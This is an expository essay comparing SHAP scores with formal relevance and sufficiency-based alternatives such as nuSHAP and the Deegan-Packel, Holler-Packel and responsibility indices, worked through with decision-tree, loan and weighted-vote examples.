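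Another possibility is to disallow every coalition that contains an irrelevant feature. In the tree, this leaves the subsets of {2,3,4}, with {2,3,4} as the new grand coalition. Each of these sets has a worth, so Shapley's theorem applies to the smaller game, and features 2, 3 and 4 score −1/16 each. The scores still add up to −3/16 because the relevant features are sufficient together. Keeping feature 1 in the game but requiring it to join last would give the same result.

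This version works for any classifier, but it cannot support the claim that irrelevant features should score zero, because it assumes that claim. The analyst has to find the irrelevant features first and then leave them out. It also doesn't correct misleading scores for relevant features whose effects cancel. Suppose a model of two yes/no features outputs 0 at (0,0), 2 at (0,1), 3 at (1,0) and 1 at (1,1), and we want to explain the output at (1,1). Changing either feature alone changes the output, so both are relevant and neither would be removed, but feature 1 still scores zero, while feature 2 scores −1/2.

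Researchers outside the group have also tried to connect the two approaches. In *Building a Bridge Between the Shapley Value, Prime Implicants and Counterfactual Explanations*, Willot (2026) asks when an analyst can build an ordinary cooperative game from other kinds of explanation, including prime implicants, which correspond to minimal sufficient sets. As in the later diagnosis, Willot looks for a suitable game rather than ruling out certain coalitions from the start.

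### Whether irrelevant features are unimportant

Both diagnoses rest on the premise that an irrelevant feature has no importance for the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva defend this premise by pointing out that an irrelevant feature appears in no irreducible rule that gives the prediction and in no minimal change that would alter it. If a sufficient set contains an irrelevant feature, some smaller set without it is also sufficient. By Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, there is no reason to choose the larger set.

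This is a good argument about what belongs in a minimal guarantee, but it does not show that the feature's value made no difference. A variant of the earlier bank example shows why. Suppose the bank approves a loan if the applicant meets at least two of three conditions: a good income, low debt and five years at the same address. One applicant has a good income and low debt but moved last year, and the bank approves the loan. Income and debt form the only minimal sufficient set, so years at the address counts as irrelevant. If all combinations are equally likely, the Shapley values are 1/3 for income, 1/3 for debt and −1/6 for years at the address. The negative score is useful because it shows that the recent move counted against the applicant, who would have been refused if either of the other conditions had also failed.

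Relevance always excludes a feature whose observed value can only count against the prediction. Suppose some set containing the recent move guaranteed approval. A longer stay could only have helped, so the other features in the set would guarantee approval by themselves. The move therefore cannot belong to a minimal sufficient set.

Feature 1 of the decision tree is such a feature. The tree can output 1 only when feature 1 is 0, so the observed value of 0 counts against the prediction of 0. That value doubles the average output, from 3/16 to 3/8, and a positive score correctly describes that effect. One case from the meningitis tree follows the same pattern. The tree predicts meningitis for a patient over five with no petechiae, the small red spots that often accompany the disease. The absence of spots is irrelevant and scores −0.143, while two relevant features, the absence of vomiting and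 a rural home, score only 0.045 each. A doctor might well want to know that the tree predicted meningitis despite the missing spots.

Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate the objection that feature 1's score has the opposite sign from the others. They reply that feature 1 plays no role in setting the prediction to 0 or in changing it. The second claim is too strong. The prediction can be changed without altering feature 1, by changing feature 2, 3 or 4, but only because feature 1 is 0. If feature 1 were 1, changing the others would have no effect. Feature 1's value therefore determines how easily the prediction could have been different.

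The objection about signs does not justify every score, because in 11.65% of the four-feature functions an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one whose score has the same sign. The scores for the numerical model of Létoffé and colleagues are even harder to defend as an explanation. Feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 1, but it scores 0 and feature 2 scores 0.25, so a user would naturally check feature 2. The scores are correct as averages over joining orders, but feature 1's score of zero means only that its two effects cancel, which a list of scores does not show.

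### Two measures or one

One could object that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. Shapley values describe how each observed value moves the average output as more of the case becomes known, while relevance describes which values belong to a minimal set that guarantees the output. Huang and Marques-Silva discuss this objection among several criticisms, some of which others had made of their earlier reports. They reply that they cannot see any meaning for the scores that would not mislead people if a decisive feature can score zero and a feature with no role in any explanation can score highest.

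Average effect is such a meaning, and the loan example shows that it can be useful. But the critics are right that advocates of Shapley values have promised more. The critics quote Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who applied Shapley values to individual predictions in 2010 and wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction receives a contribution of zero. The null player axiom guarantees zero only for a feature that never changes the worth of a coalition by joining it, so it does not cover feature 1 of the tree, which changes the worth of seven of the eight coalitions it can join. On an ordinary reading of "influence on the prediction", feature 3 of the switch model has none in the case (1,0,1), yet it scores 1/8.

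Huang and Marques-Silva also say that no sound theory can survive a single counterexample. Their counterexamples refute the common interpretation that Shapley values identify relevant features, but Shapley's theorem does not imply this, since sufficiency is not part of its axioms. The theorem therefore still holds.

They also offer adversarial examples as support in the same paper. An adversarial example is an altered input that changes the model's prediction, usually with as few alterations as possible. They prove that a feature is altered in some minimal adversarial example exactly when it is relevant. However, the features altered in a minimal adversarial example are by definition a minimal contrastive set, so this result restates the link between sufficient and contrastive sets. It shows that relevance matters to people who worry about such attacks, but it is not independent evidence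 that irrelevant features are unimportant in other senses.

Létoffé and colleagues quote 2025 work by Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, who acknowledge that studies have reported limitations of SHAP but defend it by pointing to its extensive use and to discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they call for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. The reply is fair, but a reassessment would have to begin with how each study used its scores. These examples could undermine conclusions about which values a prediction depends on, but not conclusions about which values shift a model's average output.

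### The limits of relevance as a standard

Relevance also has weaknesses as a measure of importance, because it is a yes-or-no property that ignores how often a feature matters. Consider a model with 20 yes/no features that outputs 1 if feature 1 is 1, or if the other 19 are all 1. When every feature is 1, the minimal sufficient sets are {1} and the set of the other 19, so all 20 features are relevant. But when feature 1 is 0, the model outputs 1 for only one of the 524,288 combinations of the other 19. Features 1 and 2 are both relevant, even though their Shapley values differ greatly.

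Whether a feature is relevant also depends on which inputs count. The definition of a sufficient set covers every input that agrees with the case on that set, even inputs that cannot occur. In the earlier thermometer example, two readings are always equal and the model f outputs the first one. If we count all inputs, {1} is the only minimal sufficient set at (1,1), and the second reading is irrelevant. If we count only possible inputs, the second reading also guarantees the output, because it equals the first, and both readings are relevant. The model g differs from f only on impossible inputs. Its only minimal sufficient set is {1,2} if we count all inputs, but if we count only possible inputs, it has the same minimal sufficient sets as f.

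An analyst who replaces scores with relevance still has to choose between describing the program and describing the data. Létoffé and colleagues define sufficiency both ways, over the whole range of inputs and over a sample such as the training data. Under the second definition, a set of features may count as sufficient merely because the sample contains no exception.

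## Changing the value function or counting only minimal sets

Relevance alone cannot rank features, but an analyst can build it into a value function and let Shapley's formula do the ranking. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* takes this approach. It keeps every coalition in the game and redefines the worths as

v(S) = 1 if S is a sufficient set, and v(S) = 0 otherwise.

Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik used a game of this kind in 1954 to measure power in committees. A coalition was worth 1 if it had enough votes to win, and a member's power was the share of joining orders in which that member turned a losing coalition into a winning one. Similarly, a feature's score is the share of joining orders in which the prediction becomes guaranteed when that feature joins.

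In the four-feature decision tree, {2,3,4} is the only minimal sufficient set, so the new worths form the unanimity game on {2,3,4} and the scores are (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Feature 1, which is irrelevant, had the largest score when the worths were average outputs.

A feature's new score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so every marginal contribution is 0 or 1 and contributions cannot cancel. If adding feature i makes a set sufficient, the enlarged set contains a minimal sufficient set. That minimal set must include i, because the other features were not sufficient without it, so i is relevant. Conversely, adding a relevant feature to the rest of some minimal sufficient set makes it sufficient, and Shapley's formula gives that contribution a positive weight.

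Renaming the classes also leaves the scores unchanged, since they depend only on whether the prediction changes. Counting contrastive sets instead of sufficient ones gives the same scores too. If adding a feature to S makes S sufficient, adding it to the other features outside S makes that set contrastive, and Shapley's formula gives both additions equal weight.

### A two-feature regression model

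Marques-Silva and colleagues use a family of models, one for each nonzero number a, to show how far average outputs can depart from relevance. The model outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, it outputs 1 + 2a if feature 2 is 1 and 1 − 6a if feature 2 is 0. All four inputs are equally likely, and the case to explain is (1,1).

| Coalition | Average output | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
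| ∅ | 1 − a | 0 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 1 + a | 0 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 1 |

When the value function is the average output, the two effects of feature 1 always cancel, and feature 2 scores a. The earlier numerical example has a = 1/4. With a = 1,000, feature 2 would score 1,000 even though feature 1 alone fixes the prediction. The sufficiency function gives feature 1 a score of 1 and feature 2 a score of 0 for every a.

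Changing to Baseline Shapley would not have helped. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* considers a similar model that outputs 1 if feature 1 is 1 and twice the value of feature 2 otherwise. For the case (1,1), with (0,0) as the reference case, Baseline Shapley gives feature 1 a score of 0 and feature 2 a score of 1, even though feature 1 alone fixes the output at 1.

For numerical outputs, we must choose how large a difference counts as a change. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* uses the model with a = 1/4 and a tolerance of 0.5, and lists {1} as the only minimal sufficient set. But its definition counts a difference of exactly 0.5 as no change. If feature 2 stays at 1, the output can only be 1 or 1.5, so {2} is also sufficient and the scores should be (1/2, 1/2). Létoffé and colleagues require equal outputs for this model in their later overview, which restores the scores (1, 0). With a tolerance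 of 1.5 or more, no input changes the prediction enough to count, and both scores are zero.

### A softer value function

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* also defines a value function that measures how close a set is to being sufficient. The worth of a set S is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the features in S keep their values and the others vary. In the regression model, if predictions count as the same only when they are equal, the worth is 1/2 for ∅, 1 for {1}, 1/2 for {2} and 1 for {1, 2}. The scores are therefore 1/2 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2.

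This version ignores class labels and can run in the existing SHAP software if the user replaces the model with one that outputs whether the prediction has changed. The resulting tool, sSHAP, was compared with SHAP on every input to six small decision trees with more than two possible outputs. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 4 to 15 of each tree's 16 or 24 inputs, while sSHAP never did.

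For yes/no classifiers, however, the softer function changes almost nothing. If the prediction is 1, the probability of the same prediction is the average output. If the prediction is 0, it is one minus the average output, which only reverses the sign of every score. Feature 1 of the four-feature tree would score −0.1719 and still rank first by absolute value. The guarantee about irrelevant features therefore depends on treating every set as either sufficient or insufficient, with nothing in between.

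### Estimating the scores with nuSHAP

The guarantee makes exact scores harder to compute. The usual SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time for some logic circuits whose structure makes counting easy. Computing the sufficiency scores for the same circuits is NP-hard, because a score of zero would show that a feature is irrelevant, and deciding relevance for these circuits is NP-complete. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* gives polynomial-time algorithms for models written out as complete tables, but each added yes/no feature doubles the length of the table. In 2026, Létoffé and colleagues still list exact computation as an open problem.

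Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore built nuSHAP, which estimates the scores by adding features one at a time in random orders. In each order, the feature that makes the set sufficient gets a point. A feature's estimate is its points divided by the number of orders. The method comes from Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), who showed how many orders are enough to keep the error below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. The experiments used a limit of 0.0015 and a probability of 98.5%. An irrelevant feature never gets a point, so sampling error cannot give it a positive score.

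Checking sufficiency over all possible inputs would take too long for large models, so nuSHAP searches a list of sampled inputs for a counterexample, an input that matches the case on the chosen features but has a different prediction. In one of the paper's examples, a four-feature tree with the case (1,1,1,1), 12 of the 16 inputs have a different prediction. To test {1,3,4}, the program discards eight of the 12 that differ from the case on feature 1, then two that differ on feature 3 and one that differs on feature 4. One input remains, so the set is insufficient. The only minimal sufficient set is {1,2}, and the sufficiency scores are (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), whereas the usual SHAP scores are (0, 0, −0.042, −0.208).

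A sample may not contain the counterexample showing that a set of features is insufficient. If the sample has only real readings from the earlier pair of thermometers, for example, nuSHAP gives a score of 1/2 to the thermometer that the model does not use. nuSHAP is therefore guaranteed to give zero to features that are irrelevant within the sample, which may not be the same features that are irrelevant to the model.

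Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on eleven data sets, explaining 50 predictions from each except MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from which they explained 20. To keep the comparison fair, they ran nuSHAP on the inputs that SHAP had sampled. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which compares the tops of two rankings and gives the most weight to the highest places. The table compares nuSHAP's ranking with SHAP's ranking by absolute value.

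| Data set | Model | Features | Mean overlap | SHAP, seconds | nuSHAP, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | Logistic regression | 14 | 0.31 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| corral | Logistic regression | 6 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| iris | Decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| mux6 | Decision tree | 6 | 0.69 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| connect-4 | Nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.19 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
| spambase | Nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.42 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
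| spectf | Nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.19 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| clean1 | Boosted trees | 166 | 0.17 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| coil2000 | Boosted trees | 85 | 0.08 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| dna | Boosted trees | 180 | 0.43 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| MNIST | Neural network | 784 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

The paper reports "essentially no correlation" between the two tools, which is too strong for iris and mux6. It also describes the fact that the overlap never reaches 1 as surprising. But the comparison stops at fifth place, and each place has half the weight of the one before, so identical rankings score only 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.97. For iris, which has four features, the maximum is 0.94. The highest overlaps on mux6 and iris equal these maximums, so the rankings agreed completely for some predictions.

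For most of the other data sets the disagreement is real, but it does not show which tool is wrong, because the two tools estimate different quantities. Marques-Silva and colleagues count SHAP's rankings as misleading because they differ from nuSHAP's. Someone who wants to know what shifts the average output could conclude from the same table that nuSHAP's rankings are the misleading ones.

### Indices that use only minimal sets

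An alternative is to give up Shapley's formula and compute scores directly from the list of minimal sufficient sets. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, propose three ways to do this. They note that one minimal set tells a user too little when there are several, while a complete list may be too long to read. Their scores for feature i are:

- Holler-Packel index: the number of minimal sufficient sets that contain i.
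- Deegan-Packel index: the sum of 1/|T| over the minimal sufficient sets T that contain i, so that smaller sets count for more.
- Responsibility index: 1/|T| for the smallest minimal sufficient set T that contains i, or zero if there is none.

Voting theorists had already used the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices to measure power. The responsibility index comes from work on causation.

In one of their examples, a bank rejects a 22-year-old who wants a loan for real estate. The minimal sufficient sets for the rejection are {age, credit score}, {age, bank balance} and {credit score, bank balance, purpose}. The table shows the Deegan-Packel index divided by the number of minimal sets, so that the scores add up to 1. It also shows the Shapley values of the sufficiency function for comparison.

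| Rule | Age | Credit score | Bank balance | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, sufficiency | 0.417 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| Deegan-Packel | 0.333 | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.111 |
| Holler-Packel | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Biradar and colleagues leave out the Shapley value because computing it requires the worths of sets other than the minimal ones. For the sufficiency function, the minimal sets determine those worths, since a set is sufficient exactly when it contains a minimal sufficient set. Its Shapley values therefore also depend only on the list of minimal sets.

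### Axioms for the minimal-set indices

Each of the three indices has its own axioms, but all require symmetry under relabelling and a score of zero for features that belong to no minimal sufficient set. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices also satisfy "minimal monotonicity", which means that a feature's score cannot fall if it gains minimal sets without losing any, and cannot change if its minimal sets stay the same.

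An efficiency axiom then fixes the total of the scores, which for the Deegan-Packel index is the number of minimal sets, before any rescaling. If there is only one minimal set, this total and symmetry determine the scores. If there are several, the score of a feature missing from at least one of them can be found by comparing the model with a second model whose minimal sets are only those that contain the feature. By monotonicity, the feature has the same score in both models, and the second has fewer minimal sets, so its score follows by induction. Any features that belong to every minimal set share the remainder equally.

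The same proof works for the Holler-Packel index if the total is changed to the sum, over all features, of the number of minimal sets that contain each feature. This total is hard to defend without first accepting the index, because it is the sum of the index's scores. The axioms show how the indices differ but give little reason to prefer one.

The responsibility index needs different axioms. A feature's score depends only on the size of its smallest minimal set, and is 1 if the feature is sufficient alone. Under a "contraction" axiom, the score of merged features cannot exceed the sum of their separate scores, and equals that sum when the merged features are the smallest minimal set for each of them.

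Biradar and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy minimal monotonicity and symmetry, give irrelevant features a score of zero, and always make the scores add up to 1. If {1,2} is the only minimal set, features 1 and 2 must each score 1/2. If {3,4} becomes a second minimal set, monotonicity keeps features 1 and 2 at 1/2 and symmetry gives features 3 and 4 the same score, so the total is 2. The sufficiency function's Shapley values give each feature 1/4. This violates minimal monotonicity, but the violation seems reasonable because features 1 and 2 matter less once another pair can guarantee the same prediction.

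Biradar and colleagues also tested the indices on Slack and colleagues' attack, which hides a model's reliance on race. On the data about Florida defendants, with two unrelated columns, SHAP ranked race first in 41.6% of cases. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices did so in 86.7% of cases, and the responsibility index in 94.6%. But features with equal scores shared a rank, and the responsibility index also ranked each unrelated column first in about 61% of cases. The unrelated columns do affect the program on unrealistic inputs, and a guarantee over all inputs has to account for that effect.

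### A weighted vote

Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* that voting theorists have studied many indices besides these, and that it is unclear which would suit explanation best. A weighted vote shows how much the choice of index matters. Suppose nine voters have 10, 9, 7, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 25 votes to pass. The equivalent model has nine yes/no inputs with these weights and outputs 1 if the weighted sum reaches 25. In the case to explain, every input is 1.

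The two minimal winning coalitions are the three largest voters, with 26 votes, and the two largest voters plus all six small voters, with exactly 25.

| Voter | Shapley | Deegan-Packel | Holler-Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 votes | 0.347 | 0.229 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 9 votes | 0.347 | 0.229 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 7 votes | 0.222 | 0.167 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Each with 1 vote | 0.014 | 0.0625 | 1 | 1/8 |

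A small voter completes a winning coalition only by joining eighth, with the seven-vote member last, which happens in 1 of every 72 orders. The Deegan-Packel index gives each small voter more than four times that fraction. Together the six receive 0.375, more than twice the seven-vote member's score, although they can replace that member only if all six take part. The Holler-Packel index gives each small voter the same score as the seven-vote member, and responsibility gives the seven-vote member the same score as each of the two indispensable members.

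Harsanyi dividends explain why the Shapley and Deegan-Packel columns differ. The sufficiency game is the sum of the unanimity games on the two minimal coalitions, minus the unanimity game on all nine voters. Without the subtraction, the value would be 2 when both minimal coalitions are present. A small voter's Shapley value is therefore 1/8 − 1/9 = 1/72, and the seven-vote member's is 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9. The Deegan-Packel index averages each voter's shares, such as the 1/3 or the 1/8, over the two minimal coalitions but subtracts nothing for the overlap.

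The Deegan-Packel index can even rank a weaker player above a stronger one. Marques-Silva, Mencía and Mencía (2024), in *The Sets of Power*, give an example in which trainees fail a course if their penalties reach 16 points. The six exercises carry penalties of 10, 6, 4, 2, 2 and 1 points. The six-point exercise belongs to one minimal failing set, with the ten-point exercise. The four-point exercise belongs to two, because it needs the ten-point exercise and either of the two-point ones. The Deegan-Packel index gives 0.167 to the six-point exercise and 0.222 to the four-point one, whereas the Shapley values are 0.200 and 0.117. Marques-Silva et al. call it debatable which ranking is better, but if a failing set contains the four-point exercise and not the six-point one, the trainee still fails when the six-point exercise replaces the four-point one.

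The Shapley values of the sufficiency function also improve on a yes-or-no measure of relevance by distinguishing between relevant features. In the earlier model with 20 relevant features, feature 1 scores 19/20 and each of the others scores 1/380. The Holler-Packel index scores all 20 equally.

### What a yes-or-no value function discards

These scores do not measure the size of an effect. Suppose a bank adds 100 to a credit limit for a good income and 1 for choosing paperless bills, and an applicant qualifies for both. If any change in the limit counts, only the two features together are sufficient, and they score 1/2 each. If changes of up to 1 are ignored, income scores 1 and paperless billing scores 0. If the value function is instead the average output, and all inputs are equally likely, the scores are 50 and 0.5, which an applicant would probably find more useful than either of the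 other pairs.

Sufficiency scores also don't show the direction of an effect, because they are never negative. In the earlier example of the bank that requires two of three conditions, the recent move scores zero even though it counted against the applicant. Minimal-set indices have the same limitation.

Rare exceptions can also have a large influence on the scores. Suppose a model copies feature 1 but outputs 0 if any of 19 other features takes an extreme value, which almost never happens. If feature 1 is 1 and the other values are ordinary, the output is 1, but only all 20 features together guarantee it. Each feature therefore scores 1/20, although feature 1 determines the output in nearly every case. The softer value function would give feature 1 most of the credit if it weighted inputs by how often they occur, but it does not guarantee that irrelevant features score zero.

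The scores, like relevance, depend on which inputs are considered. For the thermometer models f = x₁ and g = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂), if sufficiency is defined over all inputs, the scores at (1,1) are (1, 0) for f and (1/2, 1/2) for g. If it is defined over only the possible inputs, the scores are (1/2, 1/2) for both models.

### Choosing the value function and the allocation separately

The proposals so far either change the value function or replace Shapley's formula. Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend treating these as separate decisions. The analyst first chooses a quantity to divide, such as a prediction or the variance of a model's outputs. The analyst then chooses a value function that equals this quantity for the full set of features, and finally an efficient rule for dividing it, meaning one whose scores add up to the quantity. They regard efficiency as the only axiom that explanation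 needs, because it ties the scores to the chosen quantity.

The Weber set and the Harsanyi set are two families of efficient rules. The Weber set consists of the asymmetric Shapley values, which allow any probabilities for the joining orders. The Harsanyi set contains every rule that divides each coalition's entire dividend among its members in nonnegative shares. The Shapley value belongs to both.

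Il Idrissi and colleagues consider the value function more important than the allocation and argue that no allocation can correct a bad value function. The four-feature tree largely supports this. With average outputs, feature 1 contributes positively in every position except the last, so a rule in the Weber set gives it zero only if the feature always joins last. With the sufficiency function, every rule in the Weber set gives it zero. But changing the value function also changes the quantity of interest. With average outputs, a rule divides the difference between the prediction and its average, which is −3/16. With the sufficiency function, it divides 1, which represents the guarantee that the output is 0.

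One of their examples shows that an allocation can sometimes remove unwanted credit. A model adds two independent features. A third feature, which the model does not use, has a correlation of 0.8 with the first. The worth of a set is the share of the output's variance that it explains. The Shapley values are 0.34, 0.50 and 0.16, so the unused feature gets some of the first one's credit. "Proportional marginal effects", a rule that Herin and colleagues published in 2024, gives 0.50, 0.50 and 0. It uses the same information about variance but divides the variance in proportion to the features' contributions. However, an allocation cannot recover what the worths leave out, so no rule applied to the sufficiency function could show the applicant that income added 100 and paperless billing only 1.
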